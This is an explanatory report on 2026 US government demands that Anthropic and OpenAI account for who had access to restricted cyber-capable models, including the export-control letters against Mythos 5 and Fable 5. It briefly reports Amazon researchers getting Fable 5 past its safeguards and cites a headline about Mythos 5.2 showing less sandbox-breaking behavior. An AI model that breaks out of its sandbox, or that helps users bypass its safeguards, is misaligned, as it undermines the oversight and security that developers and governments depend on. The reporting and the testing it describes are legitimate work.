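# Government demands that AI developers account for who has access to restricted models

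## What is a restricted AI model, and what does it mean to account for access to it?

A restricted AI model is one that its developer, or a government, allows only selected organisations or people to use. Most commercial models are open to anyone who signs up and pays, but the developer of a restricted model chooses each *recipient*, an outside organisation to which it grants access. The developer usually checks beforehand who the organisation is and what it intends to do. The *access list* is the record of every recipient, and *access accounting* means giving that list to an authority and showing that it is accurate and complete. Access accounting became a political question in 2026, when the US administration and the AI company Anthropic disputed who could use Anthropic's Mythos models.

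### Why a developer withholds a model

Developers have restricted models so far mainly because the models are skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claims that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the fault. These are a developer's claims about its own product, though Anthropic adds that the software's maintainers have since patched both flaws.

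A tool that finds such flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this dual use as the reason the company's public models block most security work. Restricting the strongest model is meant to give defenders a head start, but in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

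Some officials doubted that danger was Anthropic's only reason for restricting Mythos. White House advisers, including David Sacks, speculated that the company also lacked the computing power for a wide release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. An unnamed official in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* accused the company of "fear tactics". Danger and limited computing power could both be real reasons for the restriction. Scarce computing power also gives a government another reason to care who else has access. Some White House officials worried that more recipients would slow the government's own use of Mythos.

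### Using a model and holding its weights

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately, copy it, retrain it to remove its refusals, and pass it on. The developer does not see this happen and cannot undo it.

With remote use, the user sends text to a server, through a web page or an application programming interface (API, a channel for software to call the model), and gets text back, while the weights stay on the server. The server can keep an *access log*, an automatic record of which account used the model, when, and from where. The operator can also refuse a request or close an account. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for all users after a government order, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic could not have disabled copies on its customers' own machines.

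Anthropic announced only remote access to Mythos Preview, through its own API and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An access list for such a model is therefore a list of permissions, which the developer can change at any time. Accounting for who holds a model's weights would be more like tracing copies of a document.

### The Mythos and Fable models

*Project Glasswing* is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos models for defensive security work. It began with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not plan to release generally. In June 2026 the company launched two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers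 instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted, and at launch only Glasswing partners could use it.

The restriction therefore applies to a configuration of the model, and an access list for Mythos 5 leaves out every Fable 5 user. Leaving them out is reasonable only as long as the classifiers work. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the safeguards in general), but the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods and aims to make them slow and costly.

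The arrangement has outlived those two models. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, again share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms. Glasswing itself has gone. In October Anthropic merged it into a broader Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes:

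- **Defense Access** covers work such as malware analysis and investigating incidents, mostly for teams protecting their own systems.
- **Red Team Access** adds authorised simulated attacks.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest blocks and is for a limited group with authority to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Existing Glasswing members moved here.

The tier greatly affects what a recipient can do. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5, a public model that the programme also covers, through 50 trials of multistage cyber operations. Without programme access, the safeguards stopped all 50 at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they were triggered at some point in 46 trials, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34. An authority that knew only that a firm "has access" would not know which level of safeguards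 applied to it.

The number of recipients is hard to determine from public statements. Glasswing started with eleven named partners besides Anthropic and more than 40 that the company did not name. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, which would make roughly 200. Later that month The Indian Express reported that the programme had about 100 companies and institutions. One possible explanation is that Anthropic required each new member to meet security requirements before it got access, so the number invited and the number using the model may have differed for weeks. A government that asks for a list of recipients has to specify whether it wants the organisations invited or those using the model.

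### OpenAI's restricted cyber model

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. The scheme at first offered automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By August, OpenAI had a security programme, Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

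The current restricted model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced on 5 November 2026. It is OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, with further training for authorised vulnerability research, whereas Mythos and Fable differ in their safeguards. OpenAI rates its cyber abilities "Critical", the top of its risk scale. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams After Model Finds 588* reports that selected customers of Daybreak Red got it first, that the rest of that tier will follow over the coming weeks, and that API requests must come from approved networks by default. Tying an account to a network as well as a name makes a borrowed password less useful.

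### Who gets access

Commercial partners are the largest group of publicly known recipients. Glasswing's first members included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. In the US in 2026, *trusted partner* has come to mean a recipient of early or restricted access that the government helped choose.

Government agencies also receive access to restricted models, so the access list a government demands may include its own departments. In April, Axios reported, several US agencies wanted Mythos Preview; the Departments of Energy and the Treasury, for example, could use it to find vulnerabilities in the electric grid and the financial system. By November, US public-sector security teams could apply to use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

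Outside evaluators see a model earlier than almost anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation METR and Frontier Design all examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These evaluators are not customers, so a list drawn from sales records would miss them, including the UK institute, which belongs to a foreign government.

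Cloud platforms resell the model, and they complicate the accounting more than the other groups do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners themselves, and other partners reached Mythos through them. A customer who comes through a platform may have its account and billing there. Help Net Security noted that OpenAI has a less direct view of the user, the environment and the purpose when requests arrive this way. Anthropic responded in June by requiring that all Mythos-class traffic be kept for 30 days, on other companies' platforms as well as its own.

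Contractors do security work for others, often for governments. The consulting firm Booz Allen took part in Anthropic's limited programme, and one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems, across 138 code repositories, in twelve days. A list of who has access may therefore include a contractor but not the organisation whose software the model examines.

Each recipient has *end users*, the people or software agents that use the model under the recipient's account. In Anthropic's GovCloud arrangement, account owners and administrators apply on behalf of their security teams. At least one group, Claude Enterprise customers, fits these categories badly. Help Net Security reported that they can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining the verification programme. They get the model's findings through a narrower tool.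 Whether they belong on an access list depends on whether "access" means any use of the model or only open-ended use.

### What a government may want to know, and when

A demand to account for access can mean three things. The least demanding is a list of the recipients' names, which a developer can compile from its contracts and approvals.

A government may also want proof that the list of names is complete. This is much harder to provide, because the developer has to show that nobody else has used the model. The list can omit platform customers and evaluators, and intruders do not appear in any contract. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos, according to Hindustan Times. A list of authorised recipients could have been accurate at the time and still omitted someone who was using the model.

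The most far-reaching demand is for a record of what recipients did with the model. An access log meets this only in part, because it links an account to a time and place but need not include the text of requests. Anthropic keeps that text under its 30-day rule and then deletes it in almost all cases, so a government that asked in September about use in June would find most of it gone. Anthropic says a newer option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps prompts and responses in the customer's own storage while automated monitoring runs on them, so the developer may not hold the record the government wants. The record is also sensitive, because a full account of a defender's work with Mythos would include flaws the defender had found but not yet repaired.

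When a developer must account for access matters as much as what it must report. Under *notice before access*, the developer tells the authority who is about to receive the model and may then proceed. Under *approval before access*, it must wait for consent. Under *accounting afterwards*, it reports who has had the model and perhaps what they did with it. Approval gives the government a veto, but only accounting afterwards can reveal that someone gained access without permission.

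Some real cases are hard to classify. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and the authorities received the partners' details, The Indian Express reported. That could be simple notice, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", which sounds like approval. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic vets each member of its Specialized Access tier together with the US government. This is a check before access, though the report leaves open who decides if the two disagree. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. This gives officials an early look at the model but does not by itself tell them who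 the partners are.

### Export-control terms

The US government's main instrument in 2026 came from export control. Under the Commerce Department's rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, an *export* means sending an item out of the United States, either physically or electronically. The exporter may need a licence first, depending on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

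A *deemed export* occurs when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's country. US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

In an *is-informed letter*, the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The department can require a licence this way even where the general rules do not, and the requirement applies only to the company that receives the letter.

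These ideas apply more easily to weights than to remote use, because a file of weights can cross a border, while a remote user receives only the model's answers. The Commerce Department still applied licensing to access. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions in late June, his letter lifted the licence requirement for approved companies, their non-US-citizen employees, and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to The Indian Express. A list of outside recipients would not include Anthropic's own employees.

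## What did the US government ask Anthropic to account for in 2026, and what followed?

Between April and June 2026, the White House went from informally reviewing Anthropic's lists of Mythos recipients to deciding by letter who could use the model. In between, officials learned of recipients they had not approved, and one official told a newspaper that the resulting restrictions would stay until Anthropic had accounted for everyone. Nearly everything publicly known about the lists comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. The Commerce Department's three June letters are better documented because several news organisations obtained copies and quoted from them.

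### The first 50 organisations and the list of 111

Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April. It was already discussing the model's abilities with US officials, and some government agencies also had access.

Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120, but the White House told the company it opposed the plan, Hindustan Times reported. The objection was mainly about security, and no one has reported a formal order to back it. Anthropic still had reason to listen because it was trying to repair its relationship with the administration, which had tried to cut ties with it after a dispute with the Pentagon.

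The two sides then seem to have reached an understanding. According to *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and officials reviewed and approved it. One of two anonymous White House officials told the Post that Anthropic had handed over the list "several weeks" earlier. That was probably in May, since The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* dates the Post's report to 15 June. Neither official explained why 111 organisations were acceptable when about 120 had not been. The list may have been a trimmed version of the earlier plan or a new selection.

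The White House had the names before access was granted and could object to any of them, but the arrangement only worked if Anthropic gave the model to nobody else without asking. When officials later complained, they assumed that Anthropic had accepted this condition. Neither side has published the terms, so it is hard to tell whether the company broke an agreement or the two sides had understood the sign-off differently.

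### The recipients officials had not approved

Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 more organisations already had access. The officials said the company then took days to name them, and that senior officials began to consider using export controls to take the technology back while they waited. The names included a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. One official told the Post that Anthropic had "expanded it too far and wide."

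Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. The White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom denies the allegation and told a Korean newspaper that the anonymous claims "lack verified facts". The carrier does little business in China, and the suspicion seems to have been more about its parent group. SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, gained access in the same expansion, and no one has reported an objection to that. On 17 June, after the revocation, Anthropic signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry that still named SK Telecom among Anthropic's local partners.

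The reported dates are hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware says SK Telecom was among the organisations that joined Glasswing in early June, and Anthropic announced that expansion on 2 June. But officials told the Post that the dispute over the new names led them to start considering sanctions "weeks" before the order of 12 June. The ten days between the announcement and the order leave little time for the disclosure, the delay and weeks of deliberation. Some of the new recipients may have had access before Anthropic announced the expansion, or the officials may have used "weeks" imprecisely.

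Anthropic said how many organisations were joining when it announced the expansion but declined to identify them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Officials therefore could not learn the names from the announcement, though Anthropic could still have given them to the government privately. Companies that defend power grids or hospitals might prefer that attackers not know which tools they have.

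No formal procedure for choosing recipients existed at this point. President Trump signed the executive order on AI the same day, 2 June, giving officials 60 days to work out which models needed extra scrutiny. Under the order, developers and officials would choose trusted partners together, but only through a voluntary framework the government had not yet written.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials that Thursday, according to media reports compiled in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and a Glasswing partner. One anonymous source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for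 feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks.

On Friday morning the administration asked Anthropic to send technical experts to Washington, and senior officials held several calls with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time.

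In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the Mythos or Fable models. The requirement covered every destination and all foreign persons, wherever they were. It applied until further notice, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

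The press described Lutnick's reasons in two ways. Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic likewise said that the letter lacked specific details of the concern. Both descriptions can be right. Export-control law lets the department act against the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and Lutnick seems to have invoked that risk without giving the facts behind it. (Whether the law reaches remote access to a model at all is in dispute.)

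Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had spent the spring asking which organisations had the model, but a complete list would not have solved this problem because the order restricted access by each user's citizenship. A US bank on the approved list would have been in breach if one of its foreign analysts opened Mythos 5. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

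Senior technical staff from Anthropic began talks with officials at once, meeting virtually over the weekend and then in person at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, where the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined them. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later took over the negotiations from Amodei, according to Capacity's *Fable5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance on Anthropic model ban* (2026).

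### The letter of 26 June and Annex A

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let part of the programme resume. He wrote to Brown that the talks had brought "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He lifted the model's licence requirement for the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A. He also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so Anthropic no longer had to consider the nationality of each user at an approved organisation.

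The annex named more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A source told Reuters that many Fortune 500 companies were among them, as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* reported. The department gave neither a number nor its selection criteria, according to GovCon Wire's summary of reporting in The Epoch Times. Anthropic described the institutions as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", as quoted in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

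Anthropic had drawn up the list of 111 in the spring and officials had agreed to it, with later additions depending on trust between them. Annex A, by contrast, was part of a legal instrument that the government controlled. Anyone outside it still needed a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported from its copy of the letter that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". If Anthropic added 50 organisations first and named them afterwards, it would now be breaking the law as the department read it.

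The annex was also narrower than an account of who had received Mythos. It listed the organisations that could have Mythos 5 from then on, but did not have to list those that had used Mythos Preview since April, those whose access Anthropic had revoked, or anyone who had gained access without permission.

Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. On 29 June, Capacity reported, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had still not cleared it.

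### The withdrawal of 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post on X, which said the decision followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion here means that a controlled item reaches someone who should not have it.

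Reuters saw the letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the three undertakings that Lutnick gave as his reasons for lifting the restrictions:

- Anthropic would look for security risks proactively and address them.
- It would cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

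Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Baran (2026) writes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the reporting duty covers malicious activity involving either model.

None of the three undertakings requires Anthropic to hand over a list of recipients. The duty to report malicious activity comes closest, since a useful report would probably identify the account involved. But it applies only after Anthropic has noticed such activity. The reports would not cover a recipient such as SK Telecom, which officials distrusted because of its connections but which no one has accused of misusing the model. The protocols, which neither side has published, could include rules on naming recipients.

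Fable 5 returned to general sale on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned more slowly than it legally had to. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June, that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. The licence requirement no longer applied by then, so any government say over new recipients again depended on informal agreement, as it had in May, except that both sides now knew the department was willing to issue an order.

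### Where the two accounts differ

The sharpest disagreement is about whether Anthropic kept names from the government. White House officials told the Post that Anthropic did not identify about 50 new recipients for days. A person close to Anthropic replied that the company had not withheld the name of "a partner with Mythos access" and had shared that name with "national security partners". Read strictly, this reply covers only one partner, presumably SK Telecom, and does not deny a delay.

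Both statements could be true. The person did not say who the national security partners were, so Anthropic might have given the name promptly to an intelligence agency or a testing body while White House staff were still waiting for it. If so, the two sides disagreed partly about which office a company must notify for the government to count as informed, and the administration had no published procedure that would have settled it.

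The officials said that they had been considering export controls for weeks, while the person close to Anthropic said that the administration first threatened them on Friday 12 June, after Amazon's findings. These accounts can both be true, since officials could have considered controls before threatening them. Wired's account fits with both, because in it the White House asked for SK Telecom's removal without mentioning export controls. Anthropic may not have known how seriously officials took the late names. If so, it had little chance to repair the problem before the order arrived.

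The two sides also describe that Friday differently. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He said Amodei refused and the government then issued the order "reluctantly". White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. One of the officials who spoke to the Post complained that the experts requested on Friday morning did not reach Washington until Sunday night. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that senior technical staff had been meeting officials virtually all weekend.

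This stemmed from a disagreement about how serious the bypass was. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could produce the same results, and it called the work involved routine and defensive. But it also trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Within about two weeks, the company had made the kind of fix that Sacks said Amodei had refused to make, though it still denied that the flaw had justified the order.

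One official also claimed that Anthropic had ignored the voluntary testing regime in the June executive order. This is the administration's weakest complaint, because the order had not yet fully taken effect. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received approval to deploy it.

The accounts of Chinese access are the hardest to reconcile. One person familiar with the matter told the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. But Wired reported that, only days earlier, the White House had asked Anthropic to remove a recipient over alleged ties to China. The spokesperson may have meant only the talks about Fable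 5, or may not have counted access by SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier, as Chinese access. Semafor later linked the administration's concern to SK Telecom, which may therefore be the "China-linked group".

The officials and executives who have spoken under their own names have said almost nothing about the late list. Sacks's public account covers the bypass but does not mention recipients. Anthropic's two posts discuss safeguards but not the list of 111, the later additions or SK Telecom. Accounts of the dispute over names therefore come from anonymous people on both sides, each with an interest in how the story is told. The Post disclosed its own connection to the dispute, which is that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman.

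### How many organisations had access

The published figures range from about 40 to about 200. They count different things, and some of them fit together once this is clear.

| Figure | Date | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 | 7 April | Anthropic | Unnamed organisations with Mythos Preview, in addition to 11 named partners |
| Roughly 50 | April, restated 2 June | Anthropic | All initial partners |
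| About 120 | Spring, before the June expansion | Hindustan Times, from people familiar with the matter | The total if Anthropic had added the 70 or so organisations that the White House opposed |
| 111 | Probably May | The Spokesman-Review, from one White House official | Organisations due to receive access, on the list that officials approved |
| Roughly 50 more | Before 12 June | The Spokesman-Review, from White House officials | Recipients beyond the 111 that already had access |
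| Approximately 150 | 2 June | Anthropic | New organisations joining Glasswing, each of which first had to meet security requirements |
| About 200 | 2 June | Bloomberg Government | Initial partners and new organisations together |
| More than 100 | 26 June | Semafor; CNA, from one source | US institutions with permission to use Mythos 5 |

Anthropic's figures are consistent, and the proposal for 120 also starts from the original 50. Because new organisations had to pass security checks before using the model, 200 is best read as an upper limit on how many were using it in early June.

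The White House figures are harder to interpret. Adding the 50 or so late disclosures to the list of 111 gives about 161, a total that neither side has published. Its meaning depends on whether the 111 included the original 50 partners.

If it did, about 161 organisations had access, roughly 40 fewer than Anthropic's total. The other 40 or so could be newcomers that had not yet passed the security checks. This reading fits the earlier proposal, since 111 is close to 120.

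If instead all 111 were new, about 161 newcomers had joined, close to the 150 that Anthropic announced, and the original 50 would bring the total to about 211, close to 200. The official's wording slightly favours this reading, because it described the 111 as "slated" to receive access, which the original partners already had. No source settles the matter. On either reading, Anthropic's announcement of 2 June implied more organisations than officials had approved, so the size of the expansion was public while the names remained undisclosed.

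The Asia Business Daily interprets the list of 111 as covering early access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic's figures of 2 June are for the older Mythos Preview. The Post wrote only of "Mythos", the company's "newest model". If the list was for Mythos 5, its 111 names cannot simply be added to or subtracted from the Glasswing totals, even if many of the organisations were the same.

The "more than 100" figure from late June should be kept separate from the similar figure of 111. Annex A covered US institutions, and Anthropic was still seeking access for other domestic partners and for foreign ones. The Indian Express reported that the programme had about 100 members that month, which may well be the Annex A number too. If so, it is the number of organisations whose access the government had restored, and the programme was larger.

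### Whether accounting was a condition, and whether Anthropic met it

The claim that Anthropic had to account for Mythos's recipients comes from one sentence in the Post's report. An unnamed official said the administration wanted to lift the sanctions as soon as it was convinced that Anthropic had "fully accounted" for everyone who received Mythos and had strengthened Fable's protections. "Fully accounted" is the newspaper's paraphrase of the official, and it is unclear whether the administration wanted only names, evidence that no one else had used the model, or a record of what recipients had done with it.

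None of the passages the press has quoted from the three letters made it a condition that Anthropic account for who had already received the model. In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick required licences for future access and explained how to apply. Applicants would presumably have had to name the future recipients. In the letter of 26 June, he cited progress on risks and a commitment to work on protocols, and attached a list of his own. The three undertakings in the letter of 30 June concern security risks, protocols and malicious activity.

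These quotations are only part of the text, so a sentence about recipients could have gone unquoted. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, pointed out three days after the order that the government had not made the first letter public and that most of the public record was secondhand. Such an omission is less likely for the letter of 30 June, because reporters who had seen it listed its terms, and a demand for a full account of recipients would have been among the more newsworthy.

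Officials could also have sought the accounting without making it a written condition. Lutnick wrote in both later letters that the department had evaluated diversion risks, and it is hard to judge whether a model might reach the wrong people without asking who already has it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave a similar reason to a House committee in July, when he said the June order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). "Dissemination" could refer to the late names, the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, or both, and the published account of the hearing does not show that anyone asked him which.

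Neither the administration nor Anthropic appears to have said since then that the accounting was complete. Anthropic's post of 30 June would have been a natural place to say so, but it does not mention an account of past recipients. It describes the new classifier at length and makes four commitments to the government, on early testing, information about jailbreaks and misuse, joint research, and a common industry standard. Officials may have received a full list in private and been satisfied with it, let the matter drop once the safeguards improved, or accepted Annex A as a substitute.

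Kessler told the committee that companies that bypass the nominally voluntary process in the June executive order now know his bureau can restrict who gets their models.

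## What have governments asked of other developers?

OpenAI went through a similar review two weeks after the order against Anthropic, at the government's request but without a legal order. On 26 June 2026 it opened its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies whose names officials had already seen, and it released the model to everyone 13 days later. The request came three weeks after President Trump signed an executive order on how developers and officials might choose early recipients together.

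### The executive order of 2 June

The passages on access are in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled. Trump gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as *covered frontier models*. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer would be able to:

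- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

Some press accounts, such as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, place the 30 days before public release, but in the order they come before release to the trusted partners. A covered model would therefore be restricted first to the government, and then to the government and its chosen partners. The order sets no length for the period with partners. A draft that Trump rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

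The order does not require a developer to submit a list of recipients, but officials could hardly help select partners without knowing the candidates, so a developer that takes part would have to name them. Those names would cover only the early recipients of a covered model. The order has no procedure for reporting later customers or showing who actually used the model, and it does not specify who decides when the developer and the officials disagree about a candidate.

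The government also has reasons to want recipients added. In section 2, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. His examples were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. An official reading a proposed list might therefore ask why it leaves out a water company, as well as why it includes a foreign carrier.

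The order's section on frontier models ends by barring officials from reading it as permission to require licensing or advance clearance for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also rules out any enforceable rights under the order, so a company left off a list could not use the order to challenge that decision in court.

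*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access, even if the process is voluntary.

### How officials reviewed OpenAI's customers

In April, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal security staff in Washington and required government applicants to pass the same checks as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both already working with agencies to determine who would have access to their cyber models.

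Within hours of the June order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it "gets the balance right" (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*). But two days after the signing, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that Altman was urging lawmakers to reject mandatory approval before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department.

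Three weeks later, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during GPT-5.6's preview, The Information reported. Two White House offices had made the request: the Office of the National Cyber Director and the office that advises the president on science and technology. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

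OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect officials to approve customers one by one or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Although OpenAI had shared its plan with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information.

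OpenAI and the administration have described the customer review differently. In its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI only notified the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI also said it shared names and the government gave feedback. They add that customers first had to be cleared. Altman wrote in his memo that the government was approving customers.

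After reports that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light" for general release, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies (Axios, *Scoop*, 8 July 2026).

The official was right about the law, since no one has reported a legal order to OpenAI. But Altman's memo and Lutnick's call suggest that OpenAI could not realistically have ignored an objection to a customer, especially so soon after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The review is best described as approval in practice, without legal force. It is not publicly known whether officials turned down any customers.

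The names seem to have been those of organisations. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one way the partners could reach the model was through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. OpenAI could have named all 20 partners without identifying any end users. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, versions with relaxed safeguards were also available, so approval could mean different things for different partners.

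### The administration's reasons

The fullest public explanation comes from one anonymous source, who told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials wanted to be sure that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's own results give the comparison some support. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the strongest version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview with about a third as much output.

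OpenAI nevertheless judged that Sol did not reach its "Critical" level of cyber risk. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The company had planned a broad release, so the government was restricting a model that its developer considered safe enough to sell. The limit also applied to Terra and Luna, the cheaper and less capable versions, though it is unclear from the source why they needed it.

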